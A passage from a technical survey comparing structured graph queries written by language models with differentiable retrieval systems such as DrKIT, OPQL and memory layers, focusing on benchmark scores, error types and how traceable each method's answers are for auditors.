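These scores are averages of F1, which gives partial credit when a query returns some of the right results. Cazzaro and colleagues chose it because the benchmarks' reference queries are not always reliable. One question asks only for pieces of equipment, but its reference query also returns their types. An exact comparison would fail a model that returned just what the question asked for.

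Chen and colleagues used an exact comparison on CypherBench, which has 2,348 test questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 63.4% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71.8%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the models and the measure differ.

All of these scores depend only on a query's results, so a spurious query can count as correct. This is much more likely to happen by luck with a yes-or-no question than with one whose answer is a long list of names. Chen and colleagues also report the overlap between the part of the graph that a model's query matched and the part that the reference query matched. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.775 out of 1. This measure is closer to what an auditor needs because it compares the facts behind the answers.

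Longer queries are harder, though there is little evidence on hops specifically. Cazzaro and colleagues trained small models and found errors in 20% of queries with one node and 40% of those with five. A chain of five nodes has four hops. The two leading models also scored lower on the part of ZOGRASCOPE that tests length than on the ordinary part. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.3 to 57.8, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 73.9 to 63.8.

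Most failed queries raise no error. In Chen and colleagues' test, 93.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's queries ran without an error message, but only 63.4% gave the right result. So about four fifths of its failures were queries that ran normally and returned wrong rows or nothing. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in a system that forces the model to write valid Cypher. All 200 test queries were valid, but only 79.5% gave the correct answer.

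Chen and colleagues sort the errors into eight families, and in seven of them the query can still run. The model may, for example, follow a relation in the wrong direction, leave out a hop, or fail to connect two hops. In the Grateful Dead query, it might fail to connect them by writing ?singer in the lead-singer pattern and ?person in the birth-year pattern. Nothing would then require the two variables to refer to the same person, and the query would return every birth year in the database. With the five facts above, it would still return only 1942, because Garcia and Lindsay were born in the same year. The mistake would show in the polynomial, sb + sb′, which would include Lindsay's birth year.

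Provenance would help with another of their examples, a question about how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The database stores nearly every one of these relations as two arrows, one in each direction. A query that ignores direction counts each country twice without giving an error message, but the provenance of each country would contain two derivations where a reviewer would expect one.

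CypherGuard, built by Chen and colleagues, tries to correct such errors automatically. It gives the model examples and a list of rules drawn from earlier failures, then makes whatever repairs can be inferred from the database's structure. If the query still fails or returns nothing, the system tries to repair it up to three times. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on CypherBench from 63.4% to 88.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.8% to 94.7%. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, from 47.4% to 56.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 56.6% to 62.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the remaining errors on CypherBench were queries that returned wrong rows, which the system has no general way to detect.

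The repairs also create a risk for audits, because CypherGuard treats every empty result as a failure. When a query returns nothing, the system reverses all the arrows and keeps the new version if it returns any rows. If the database had no entry for the Grateful Dead's singer, an empty result would be correct, but the system would keep looking for a query that returned something. The scores on the second dataset can't be used to measure how often this happens, because Chen and colleagues removed the questions whose reference query returns nothing. An audit trail for such a system should include every draft of the query and the result that led to each change.

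## How does differentiable retrieval follow a chain of entities?

A database engine either finds a matching fact or finds nothing. This keeps its record exact, but makes it harder to train a system that queries it. If the system queries for the wrong relation, the wrong answer doesn't show how to adjust the query, because a small change in the query doesn't produce a small change in the answer.

Differentiable retrieval replaces the exact match with a weighted one. Each stored item gets a weight that depends on how similar it is to the query, so a small change in the query produces a small change in the answer. The training algorithm can then calculate how to adjust each parameter to make the right answer more likely. Researchers built most of the systems below between 2015 and 2021, before large language models became the main approach to question answering. These systems are now mainly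 of historical interest, but recent language-model designs still use the same kind of lookup.

### Key-value memory

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) trained a network on very short stories. In one, Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and the network has to say where the apple is. An earlier memory network had picked the single best-matching sentence at each step, and its designers had to label the relevant sentences in the training data. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the single choice with weights over all the sentences, so they could train the network from the answers alone.

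The lookup has two parts. Write q for the query vector, kᵢ for the vector that the network compares with it (the key) and vᵢ for the vector that it returns (the value):

pᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

o = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

The product q · kᵢ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The top formula, a softmax, turns these products into positive weights pᵢ that add up to 1. The bottom formula averages the values using these weights.

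Suppose the query is for the Grateful Dead's lead singer, and the memory has one entry for Jerry Garcia and one for Bob Weir. If their keys score 2.00 and 1.15, the exponentials are 7.39 and 3.16, so Garcia gets a weight of 0.7 and Weir 0.3. The memory then returns 0.7 times Garcia's vector plus 0.3 times Weir's.

To read the memory again, the network adds the result o to the old query q and uses q + o as the next query. On questions that needed two sentences, a second read cut the error rate from 62.0% to 15.6%. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call each read a hop, but a read doesn't have to follow a relation from one entity to another. The network works with sentences and vectors and has no list of entities.

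In their network, the key and the value both come from the same sentence. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) let the key and the value hold different content. For a fact from a knowledge graph, the key contains the subject and relation, such as "Blade Runner, directed by", and the value contains the object, Ridley Scott. They also stored every fact in reverse so the network could answer which films Scott directed. For plain text, the key can be a short window of words and the value can be the entity at its centre.

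To save time, Miller and colleagues filtered the entries once, before the first read, and kept only those whose keys shared a reasonably rare word with the question. This suited their one-hop questions about films, but it could break a chain. The question about the Grateful Dead's lead singer doesn't contain Garcia's name, so the filter could remove the entry for his birth year before the network had retrieved his name.

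### Soft steps through a knowledge graph

Averaging the values mixes Garcia and Weir into one vector. *Scalable Neural Methods for Reasoning With a Symbolic Knowledge Base* (Cohen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps entities separate with a vector x that has one position for each entity in the graph. The number in Garcia's position is his weight, and most positions contain 0.

Dhingra and colleagues write a hop from a set of entities X along a relation R as X.follow(R). For the soft version, Cohen and colleagues turn each relation into a matrix with a row and a column for every entity. The matrix for "lead singer" has a 1 in the Grateful Dead's row and Garcia's column because the graph lists Garcia as a lead singer of the band. Multiplying x by this matrix moves the weight on the band to its lead singers.

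The system doesn't know at first which relation the question is about, so it gives a weight to each one. Write r[k] for the weight of relation k and Mₖ for its matrix. Then

follow(x, r) = x · Σₖ r[k] Mₖ

Suppose the graph lists Garcia and Weir as lead singers and Garcia as the lead guitarist. Based on the question, the network gives "lead singer" a weight of 0.3 and "lead guitarist" 0.4. It gives the other 0.3 to relations for which the graph has no facts about the band. For the next hop, it gives "birth year" a weight of 1.

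| Hop | Result | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jerry Garcia | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Bob Weir | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1942 | 0.7 × 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1947 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.3 |

The system answers 1942, but more than half of Garcia's weight came from the wrong relation. A reviewer needs the relation weights to see this, because the chain looks fairly confident and correct from the entities alone. The weights are readable in this design because each one belongs to a named relation.

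The calculation is closely related to the provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues. The polynomial for 1942 was (s + g) · b, where s is the lead-singer fact, g is the lead-guitarist fact and b is Garcia's birth year. Setting s = 0.3, g = 0.4 and b = 1 gives 0.7. The soft hops add up the same derivations as the database engine, so a reviewer who has all the weights can calculate each derivation's contribution.

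Cohen and colleagues also prove that the entities with non-zero weight after a hop are exactly those that a logical step would reach from the weighted entities along the weighted relations. In one of their models, however, the relation weights come from a softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. Every relation in the graph therefore belongs to R, if only slightly, and the guarantee excludes only entities with no connection at all to the weighted ones.

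For longer chains, the system feeds the result of one hop into the next:

xₜ = follow(xₜ₋₁, rₜ)

Training adjusts the functions that compute the relation weights rₜ from the question. The model doesn't have to learn the facts because they are already in the matrices.

The method also works with large graphs. An ordinary matrix for each relation would be almost entirely zeros, so Cohen and colleagues store the facts as a numbered list, with three compact matrices that record each fact's subject, relation and object. One hop finds the facts whose subjects have weight, multiplies each subject's weight by the weight of the fact's relation, and passes the result to the fact's object. They ran this on 43.7 million facts from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, and estimated that a key-value memory would have needed 67 gigabytes for the same facts.

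The number of hops a question needs isn't always known in advance. For one dataset, Cohen and colleagues added the result of a one-hop route to that of a two-hop route. *TransferNet* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) predicts a weight for each possible number of hops and takes the weighted average of the results. The trace of such a system should include these weights, because otherwise it could show a sensible two-hop chain when most of the answer's score came from the one-hop route.

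When TransferNet uses text, it also multiplies each candidate's final score by a number it predicts from the question alone. Shi and colleagues added this because a sentence such as "Harry Potter was published in" can lead to either the United Kingdom or 1997, and the word "where" in the question rules out the year. The fix is reasonable, but it lets the system favour an answer for its type without using the chain. Min and colleagues found a similar shortcut in HotpotQA.

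### From a graph to a text corpus

Knowledge graphs have gaps that text often fills. Dhingra and colleagues' DrKIT system follows chains of entities through a virtual knowledge base, an index of vectors computed from text and searched as if it were a knowledge graph.

The index has one vector for each mention of an entity in the text. A version of BERT computes each vector from the passage around the mention. Since ordinary BERT vectors worked poorly, Dhingra and colleagues first trained this encoder to fill in facts from an existing knowledge graph, with prompts such as "Jerry Garcia, birth place, ?". They then computed all the vectors once and kept them fixed, because changing the encoder later would have meant recomputing the whole index.

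Write q for the question and zₜ for the entity reached after hop t. DrKIT calculates

Pr(zₜ | q) = Σ Pr(zₜ | q, zₜ₋₁) · Pr(zₜ₋₁ | q)

where the sum runs over every possible previous entity zₜ₋₁. In words, the probability of reaching 1942 is the probability of being at Garcia times the probability of going from Garcia to 1942, plus the same product for Weir and everybody else. The process starts with the entities named in the question.

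Each hop has four steps:

1. **Expansion.** DrKIT finds the mentions in passages that match the name of a current entity. It scores the match with TFIDF, a method that counts shared words and gives rare words more importance.
2. **Search.** It turns the question and the current entities into a query vector, then searches the whole index for the K mentions whose vectors fit best. These are mentions of the right sort of thing, such as birth years.
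3. **Filtering.** It keeps only mentions found by both the expansion and the search. It multiplies each one's relevance score by the weight of the entity that led to it.
4. **Aggregation.** It combines mentions of the same entity. Taking the highest-scoring mention worked better than adding them up. A softmax then turns the scores into weights for the next hop.

Suppose the hop from the Grateful Dead again gives Garcia 0.7 and Weir 0.3. The search for birth years returns the four mentions below, with invented relevance scores. For simplicity, each musician's article names nobody else.

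| Mention | Weight from previous hop | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, in Garcia's article | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1947, in Weir's article | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 1995, in Garcia's article | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1942, in Mark Lindsay's article | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The search rated Lindsay's birth year as relevant as Garcia's, but the filter removed it because his article mentions neither of the current entities. The highest product for 1942 is 2.8. A plain softmax over the three remaining years gives weights of 0.76 to 1942, 0.15 to 1947, and 0.09 to 1995, the year of Garcia's death.

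A reviewer can't read these weights as the system's confidence in each person. Garcia and Weir started at 0.7 and 0.3, and their birth years were equally relevant, but the softmax exaggerated the difference, so the weights on the two years have a ratio of about 5 to 1. DrKIT has a temperature setting that controls how much the softmax exaggerates differences, and a reviewer would have to know its value to compare weights between hops.

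### Why the co-occurrence filter matters

Dhingra and colleagues tested DrKIT on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, with and without the filter. Removing the filter reduced the share of questions with a correct top answer from 0.860 to 0.548 for two-hop questions and from 0.876 to 0.488 for three-hop questions. The share for one-hop questions was almost the same, at 0.844 with the filter and 0.845 without.

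The running example suggests why the damage begins at the second hop. For one hop, the question names the starting entity, so its vector can lead the search to the right passages. At the second hop, the system needs a birth year near Garcia's name, but the question doesn't name him. The query vector includes some information about him, but only the filter, which works roughly like the join in a structured query, requires the year to come from a passage that mentions him. Without the filter, Lindsay's 1942 in the table would score the same as Garcia's, as would any other musician's birth year with a relevance of 4.

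Dhingra and colleagues explain the filter by its role in training. It confines the system to chains of entities that appear together in text, which keeps the number of possible routes manageable. Without the filter, any of MetaQA's roughly 43,000 entities could be the intermediate entity, and the training data contain only the final answer.

But appearing in the same passage is a much weaker connection than being linked by a fact. If a passage gives Garcia's birth year as 1942 and Weir's as 1947, it matches both names, so each year receives a weight of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The filter then doesn't distinguish Garcia's birth year from Weir's, and the choice depends entirely on the relevance scores. This error couldn't occur in a database engine, because each birth year would be in a separate fact with its own subject.

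Each mention in DrKIT's index corresponds to particular words in a particular passage. A reviewer can't read the mention's vector, but can open the passage and check whether it says that Garcia was born in 1942.

### OPQL puts the relation in the key

DrKIT's encoder learned from an existing knowledge graph, so it may work badly for relations that the graph lacks. *Reasoning Over Virtual Knowledge Bases With Open Predicate Relations* (Sun, Verga and colleagues, 2021) introduces OPQL (Open Predicate Query Language), a system meant to build the index from text alone. The text only needs to have its names linked to entities.

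OPQL indexes pairs of entities instead of single mentions. For the sentence "Jerry Garcia was the lead singer of the Grateful Dead," the key combines a vector for the topic entity, the Grateful Dead, with a vector for the relation the sentence describes. The value is the vector for the target entity, Jerry Garcia. The reverse pair, from Garcia to the band, has a separate entry.

OPQL gets the relation vector by replacing both names with a placeholder and running the sentence through a language model. It learns, without labels such as "lead singer", to give similar vectors to sentences about the same pair of entities and different vectors to sentences about different pairs. Because the names are hidden, it has to rely on the rest of the sentence, which should help it recognise the same relation between another band and singer.

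The query has the same structure as the keys. Write e for the vector of the current topic entity, r for the relation vector computed from the question, and Wₜ for a matrix that OPQL learns separately for each hop:

query at hop t = W · [e ; Wₜ r]

The semicolon means that OPQL concatenates the vectors, and W is another learned matrix. OPQL retrieves the k entries with the highest scores and applies a softmax to those scores. It also checks that each entry's topic entity is among the current entities, which is a stricter filter than DrKIT's. The passage that gives both men's birth years would produce separate entries for Garcia and 1942 and for Weir and 1947, provided the years count as entities. It could also produce a bad entry for Garcia and 1947, since both appear in the passage, but the relation vector for that pair should be different.

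The relation is harder to read in OPQL than in Cohen and colleagues' design, where a reviewer could see "lead guitarist: 0.4". OPQL computes one relation vector for the whole question and transforms it for each hop, and the numbers in the vector are unlabeled. The closest substitute for a readable relation is the sentence behind a retrieved entry. A single source sentence isn't always available, because for the largest corpus Sun and colleagues averaged the keys of up to five randomly chosen sentences about each pair of entities.

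### Mixing retrieved facts with the model's own prediction

*Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) connects a language model, which can already predict many answers from its weights, to a memory of 1.54 million facts from the Wikidata knowledge graph. The memory groups facts by subject and relation. The key for (Grateful Dead, lead singer) would return the set {Jerry Garcia, Bob Weir}, and the system would weight the two according to the question. The system makes one such lookup per answer.

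To combine the two sources, the system computes c, a vector that represents the model's own prediction, and f, the vector that it retrieved. The final vector is

λc + (1 − λ)f

λ is the weight given to a special "null" entry in the memory. During training, the system learns to retrieve this entry when no stored fact connects the question to the answer. If λ = 0.2, the retrieved vector gets a weight of 0.8.

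Sun and colleagues took over this design for a language-model version of OPQL, but changed the formula. With m for the model's own prediction and e for the retrieved vector, the result is

m + (1 − λ)e

In the formula, λ must be small when the memory has a relevant entry, because a large λ would suppress the retrieved vector. The accompanying text instead describes λ as large in that case.

The change matters because the model's own prediction now always counts in full. Suppose somebody asks for Jerry Garcia's birth year. The memory returns 1942, but the model's own prediction favours 1947, and λ is 0.2. Each source gives a score to each year, and the formulas combine them as follows:

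| | 1942 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Retrieved vector | 3 | 1 |
| *Facts as Experts* formula | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |
| OPQL formula | 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 | 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 |

With the same retrieved fact and the same λ, one formula gives 1942 and the other gives 1947. A trace with the right fact and a low λ is therefore not enough to show where the answer came from. A reviewer also needs the scores that the model would have given without the memory. The difference doesn't mean that OPQL's version makes more mistakes, because real models would adjust their vectors to the formula during training.

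For a two-hop question, the mixed vector becomes the topic of the next query, so the second lookup starts from a combination of the retrieved entity and whatever the model predicted from its weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the relation vector in this version may contain information about the topic entity, because the question's text still includes its name. They could have prevented this by encoding a second copy of the question with the name hidden, but that would have doubled the computation in the most compute-heavy layers.

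### Where the trace can go wrong

All these systems can print a list of weighted entities after each hop, or at least the highest-scoring entries. Whether the list is a good explanation depends partly on how the system learned to produce it.

Most of these systems learn only from the final answer, which creates the same problem as spurious queries. If a passage about 1960s bands led the system to give Mark Lindsay the 0.7 that should have gone to Garcia, the answer 1942 would still get 0.7, so the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) would be the same. The system can also spread its weight over several wrong routes at once.

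*Facts as Experts* (Verga et al.) is a partial exception because it also trains the lookup directly. It counts a key as correct if the question mentions the key's subject and the key's set of objects contains the answer. But for a question about the Grateful Dead's lead singer, the key (Grateful Dead, lead guitarist) also passes, because its set contains the answer, Garcia.

Averaging can also produce a query that fits somebody who isn't on the list. After the first hop, both DrKIT and OPQL build the next query from a weighted average of the entity vectors, with weights here of 0.7 and 0.3. If Garcia's vector were (1, 0) and Weir's (0, 1), the average would be (0.7, 0.3). Another musician whose own vector was (0.7, 0.3) would produce the same query with a weight of 1. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, so an exact match is unlikely, but a close one is still possible. DrKIT is especially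 likely to confuse entities with similar names, because it makes an entity's vector by averaging the vectors of the words in its name.

DrKIT and OPQL reduce this problem by filtering the results against the actual list of entities. The language-model version of OPQL, however, carries forward only the mixed vector. A reviewer can look up the entities closest to that vector, but this only reconstructs the step, because the system never selected an entity there.

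The last difficulty is that these systems discard some of the information they could use. Because searching millions of items would otherwise be too slow, DrKIT keeps only K mentions, OPQL keeps only k entries, and TransferNet, when it works with text, ignores relations that start from low-scoring entities. *Facts as Experts* keeps only the top key in its main experiments, and if a key has more than 32 objects, it drops the extra ones at random.

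Keeping only the top-scoring entries can make an uncertain step look certain. With the earlier scores of 2.00 and 1.15, OPQL would give Garcia a weight of 0.7 and Weir 0.3 if it kept two entries. If it kept only one, the softmax would give Garcia a weight of 1, and Weir would not appear in the trace. A reviewer couldn't tell whether Weir had narrowly missed the cut-off or had never been in the index.

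In DrKIT, the cut also affects which chains are possible, because the search picks the best K mentions from the whole corpus before the filter is applied. If thousands of other birth years fit the query better, Garcia's never reaches the filter. The trace should therefore include K, the scores of the retained items and, ideally, those of a few items just below the cut.

### From fact memories to memory layers

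The same lookup later became a component of language models. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) added a very large key-value memory to a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A 12-layer model with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer model without one and ran twice as fast.

The main obstacle was the computation needed to compare a query with every key. Keeping only the top k values doesn't avoid this, because the model still has to score all the keys to find them, as *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) explains. The 2019 design builds each key from two halves, so 1,000 possible first halves and 1,000 possible second halves give a million keys. The model also splits the query in two and scores each half separately, which takes 2,000 comparisons. A key's total score is the sum of its two halves' scores, so the best keys must be combinations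 of high-scoring halves, and the model only has to check those.

*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) extended the approach to several million key-value pairs. Its memory replaces a feed-forward layer in the transformer and uses almost the same formula as in 2015. It scores the keys, keeps the top k, applies a softmax and returns the weighted sum of the values. *MoME* (2026) also uses sparse lookup.

*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates these memories from mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by running only a few of their sub-networks for each input. Engram, a design from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), instead selects a few stored entries. The survey also covers kNN-LM, whose memory pairs passages of text with the words that came next. Someone auditing kNN-LM could in principle trace an entry back to its source.

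That isn't possible in the same way with *Memory Layers at Scale*, where training adjusts the keys and values like the model's other weights. Nobody decides what a row means, whereas in *Facts as Experts* an engineer assigned the key (Grateful Dead, lead singer) to a particular row. The model also looks up several rows for every word or word fragment it processes, and it doesn't pass a list of entities from one lookup to the next. An engineer could log every row the model used to produce the answer 1942, along with its exact weight, and still not know whether any of them concerned Jerry Garcia.

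## How do differentiable retrieval and structured queries compare?

The two approaches are hard to compare fairly because they usually draw on different knowledge stores. A structured query searches a database, while systems such as DrKIT and OPQL search an index made from text. If one system answers more questions than another, the reason may be how it looks up facts or which facts it has.

### Film questions and half a database

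MetaQA, the film benchmark that Dhingra and colleagues used to test DrKIT's filter, has about 400,000 questions. Its designers took chains of one to three facts from a knowledge graph about films and turned them into questions with templates, such as "Who starred in the movies directed by Christopher Nolan". The usual score is Hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct. Sun and colleagues list these scores for systems that answer from text:

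| System | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| PullNet | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| DrKIT | 86.0 | 87.6 |
| OPQL | 88.5 | 87.1 |

PullNet is a neural network that fetches more text around promising entities at each step. In training, it used the film database to find the shortest path from the question's entity to the answer. DrKIT did better than PullNet without using those paths. OPQL's lead on two hops depended on extra training with one-hop film questions. Without that training, it scored 84.7 and 84.3.

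Systems with the complete database still scored higher than DrKIT. Dhingra and colleagues report that DrKIT closed about 30% of the gap between text and database systems on two-hop questions and 70% on three-hop questions, which implies database scores in the high nineties and low nineties, respectively. Database systems have an advantage here because every question began as a path through a database.

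Real databases have gaps, so Dhingra and colleagues also tested the methods with half the facts removed. The best method that used only the remaining half scored 52.1 on two-hop questions and 59.7 on three-hop questions. DrKIT, pretrained with half the database, scored 83.4 on both.

DrKIT's large lead in this test mainly shows that complete text is better than half a database. DrKIT lost half of the database facts used to pretrain its encoder but kept all of the text it answers from, while the database method lost half of the facts it answers from. If each fact has a 50% chance of surviving and only one chain leads to the answer, a two-hop chain survives 25% of the time and a three-hop chain 12.5%. The database method scored higher than those rates, probably because many film questions have several right answers and Hits@1 requires only one. A comparison of the lookup methods would have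 to delete the same facts from the text as well.

A database can also lack a whole relation. If a graph has no relation for a band's sound engineer, a query can't find the engineer, even if hundreds of passages name them. DrKIT may have a milder form of this problem because its encoder learned from a knowledge graph. To test this, Sun and colleagues left some relations out of DrKIT's pretraining and used questions that needed at least one of them. DrKIT's score fell sharply, while OPQL's stayed about the same. But they withheld the relations only from DrKIT, so OPQL's training text could still express them. The test therefore shows that OPQL doesn't depend on a database's list of relations, but not that it can handle a relation absent from its training text.

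### Natural-language questions

WebQuestionsSP has 4,737 questions in ordinary language, and ComplexWebQuestions extends it with 34,689 harder ones. Sun and colleagues tested OPQL-LM, the language-model version of OPQL, on both. Systems that used Freebase did better:

| System | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| OPQL-LM | 51.9 (Hits@1) | 40.7 (Hits@1) |
| Best system with Freebase | 69.0 (F1) | 47.2 (Hits@1) |

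The WebQuestionsSP scores use different measures, Hits@1 and F1. If the correct answers to a question are Jerry Garcia and Bob Weir, a system that returns only Garcia scores 100 on Hits@1 but 67 on F1, because Weir is missing. F1 is usually stricter, so the real gap may be larger than it looks.

The Freebase systems also differ from each other. The one that scored 69.0 translates each question into a program and executes it, so it fairly represents structured queries. The one that scored 47.2 is a version of PullNet, which ranks entities with a neural network. The ComplexWebQuestions comparison is therefore between two stores, Freebase and text. PullNet scored only 13.1 on the same questions when it answered from text, which shows how much the store matters.

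Systems that use Freebase have an advantage because the benchmarks' correct answers are Freebase entities. OPQL-LM used Wikidata's identifiers instead, and after the conversion only 88.2% of the WebQuestionsSP questions still had an answer it could give.

A bigger problem was that OPQL's memory had a relevant entry for only 54.6% of the WebQuestionsSP questions. When the entry existed, OPQL found it 85.4% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 46.6%, which matches OPQL's score with its memory alone. OPQL therefore lost 45.4 points to missing entries and only 8 to faulty lookup. *Facts as Experts*, a similar design with database facts in its memory, scored 54.7%.

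More data doesn't help as much as these figures suggest, because each new entry is another one the model could wrongly pick. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the memory to cover 82.9% of the questions, OPQL-LM gained only 1.8 points. Systems that extract part of a graph and rank the entities in it face the same trade-off. *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced Model for Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that a larger extract was more likely to contain the answer, but accuracy dropped sharply once the extract had more than 5,000 entities.

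On ComplexWebQuestions, OPQL's memory contained both hops for only 22.1% of the questions that chain two facts. The memory alone scored 18.5 on the whole benchmark, so most of OPQL-LM's 40.7 must have come from the language model. T5, a language model with no separate memory, scored 38.7.

### What weighted lookup approximates badly

A structured query returns every row that matches. DrKIT can't return more entities than the K mentions it keeps, so with K = 100 it would miss at least half of a list of 200 films. Common benchmarks don't show how serious this limit is. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) notes that one widely used set of queries excludes any with more than 100 answers.

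Counting is harder still, because a ranking doesn't show where the correct answers stop. If a system gives Garcia a weight of 0.7 and Weir 0.3, the band may have two lead singers, or it may have one and the weights reflect uncertainty about who it is. A cut-off of 0.5 would give a count of one and 0.2 would give two, whereas a database engine counts the matching rows and needs no cut-off.

Differentiable retrieval can get negation wrong even when it finds the right people. Garcia and Weir both played guitar, but a softmax divides a total weight of 1 between them. If it gives Garcia 0.7 and Weir 0.3, a system that subtracts each weight from 1 will rate Weir as probably not a guitarist. Scoring each person independently would avoid this error. Database queries can also get negation wrong, because they usually treat a missing fact as false. If nobody has recorded that Weir played guitar, a query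 for non-guitarists will return him.

Longer chains give errors more chances to build up, although DrKIT scored slightly higher on MetaQA's three-hop questions than on its two-hop questions. Dhingra and colleagues also built a harder test from Wikidata, with questions such as "Helene Gayle, employer, founded by, ?" and articles that DrKIT hadn't seen in training. On this test, DrKIT scored 83.4 on one hop, 46.9 on two and 24.4 on three. OPQL did a little better, with 49.2 on two hops and 29.7 on three. If each hop had independently succeeded 83.4% of the time, DrKIT would have scored about 70 on two hops and 58 on three. The longer questions may contain harder hops, so the method may not be responsible for the whole drop.

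Structured queries also get worse with length, although the database engine runs long queries as accurately as short ones. A longer chain needs more facts to be present in the database, and Cazzaro and colleagues found that language models make more mistakes when they write longer queries.

### Predicting facts that are missing

An exact query can't return a fact that is missing from the graph, but some neural systems try to predict it from the facts that are present. If Garcia's birth year were missing, such a system might infer from his membership in a 1960s band that he was probably born in the 1940s.

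Query embeddings do this by representing the whole query as a shape in the same space as the entities. Query2Box, which uses a box, starts at the point for the Grateful Dead, then moves and enlarges it into a box that covers the band's likely lead singers. It moves and enlarges the box again to cover their likely birth years, and ranks entities by how close they are to the final box. BetaE, which Ren and Leskovec introduced in 2020, uses Beta distributions instead of boxes. It can negate a query by replacing each of a distribution's two parameters with its reciprocal, which turns regions of high probability into regions of low probability.

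These shapes can be a poor fit for the facts already in the graph. In *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries*, Sun, Arnold and colleagues (2020) found that Query2Box often missed answers that followed directly from stored facts. They suggest that a model that generalises well can't store every detail of a large graph unless its vectors are impractically large.

Their own system, EmQL, stores a set of entities in two parts. One is the average of the entities' vectors, which shows roughly where the set is. The other is a count-min sketch, a compact table of the entities' weights. The sketch adds each entity's weight to several slots, which other entities may share. To look up an entity's weight, EmQL takes the smallest number in its slots, because sharing a slot can only make the number too large. EmQL uses the average to find nearby entities and the sketch to discard those that don't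 belong.

Sun, Arnold and colleagues estimate that the sketch makes an error about 1 time in 50 for sets of fewer than 100 entities. The average works badly for a set of unlike things. In their example, the average of a kangaroo and an ashtray may be far from both.

*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020) introduces CQD, which scores each fact separately and then combines the scores. Researchers call a fact in the graph a link, and a link predictor is a model that estimates how likely one is to be true. Write φ for its score, between 0 and 1. Using multiplication for "and", CQD's score for the answer 1942 is

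max over v of φ(Grateful Dead, lead singer, v) · φ(v, birth year, 1942)

where v can be any entity. If the two scores through Garcia are 0.9 and 0.8, that route gets 0.72. If the scores through Mark Lindsay are 0.1 and 0.9, his route gets 0.09. CQD keeps the higher score and can report Garcia as the intermediate entity. It trains only on single links, so it doesn't need millions of complex queries as training examples.

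*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the original CQD can't handle negation and that its link scores aren't necessarily comparable. A score of 0.8 for "birth year" may mean less certainty than 0.8 for "lead singer", but the multiplication treats them the same. Predicted links are also a problem for audits. If CQD predicted Garcia's birth year, it can report that it used that link, but a reviewer has no stored fact to check.

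Scores on complex queries made these methods look better at chaining predictions than they were. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined two standard benchmarks, FB15k-237 and NELL995, which hide some of a graph's facts and test whether a system can still find the answers. For 98.1% of the two-hop query-answer pairs in FB15k-237 and 97.6% in NELL995, the system had to predict only one missing link because the other was already in the training data.

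For three-hop queries in FB15k-237, the scores of QTO, one of the strongest systems they tested, depended heavily on how many links were missing:

| Missing links | Share of pairs | QTO's score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97.2% | 15.8 |
| Two | 2.7% | 4.5 |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0 |

The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct answer 100 points for first place, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on. QTO's overall score was 15.6, almost the same as its score with one missing link. Very few pairs had three missing links, so the score of 5.0 is less reliable.

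Gregucci and colleagues also changed CQD to give the highest possible score to any link in the training data. This combination of exact lookup and prediction improved CQD's results in 13 of 14 comparisons. They built new benchmarks with equal numbers of easy and hard pairs. On their harder version of FB15k-237, the best score was 46.7 for one link, 5.3 for two and 4.5 for four. No system scored above 10.6 on any type of query with negation in the new benchmarks.

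*Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compares neural methods on these benchmarks with a method that needs no training. In its example, the question is where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located. If the graph doesn't contain his team, the method replaces Judge with a blank and counts the locations of all baseball players' teams. The United States ranks near the top, even though the method ignores who the question is about.

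On three-hop queries in the harder FB15k-237, the neural methods were at best slightly more accurate than this method, which ignores the starting entity. They scored between 2.4 and 4.0, and it scored 3.9. With only one link to predict, the neural methods were clearly better, at 40.6 to 46.7 against 31.5. Their top answers overlapped little with this method's, so they aren't just doing the same counting.

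### Recent comparisons on the same questions

Recent studies mostly compare ways of supplying facts to a language model. The vector retrieval they use fetches passages that resemble the question and, unlike DrKIT, doesn't pass a weighted set of entities from one hop to the next. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) argues that vector retrieval struggles with multi-hop questions because it misses passages about entities that the question doesn't name, such as Garcia.

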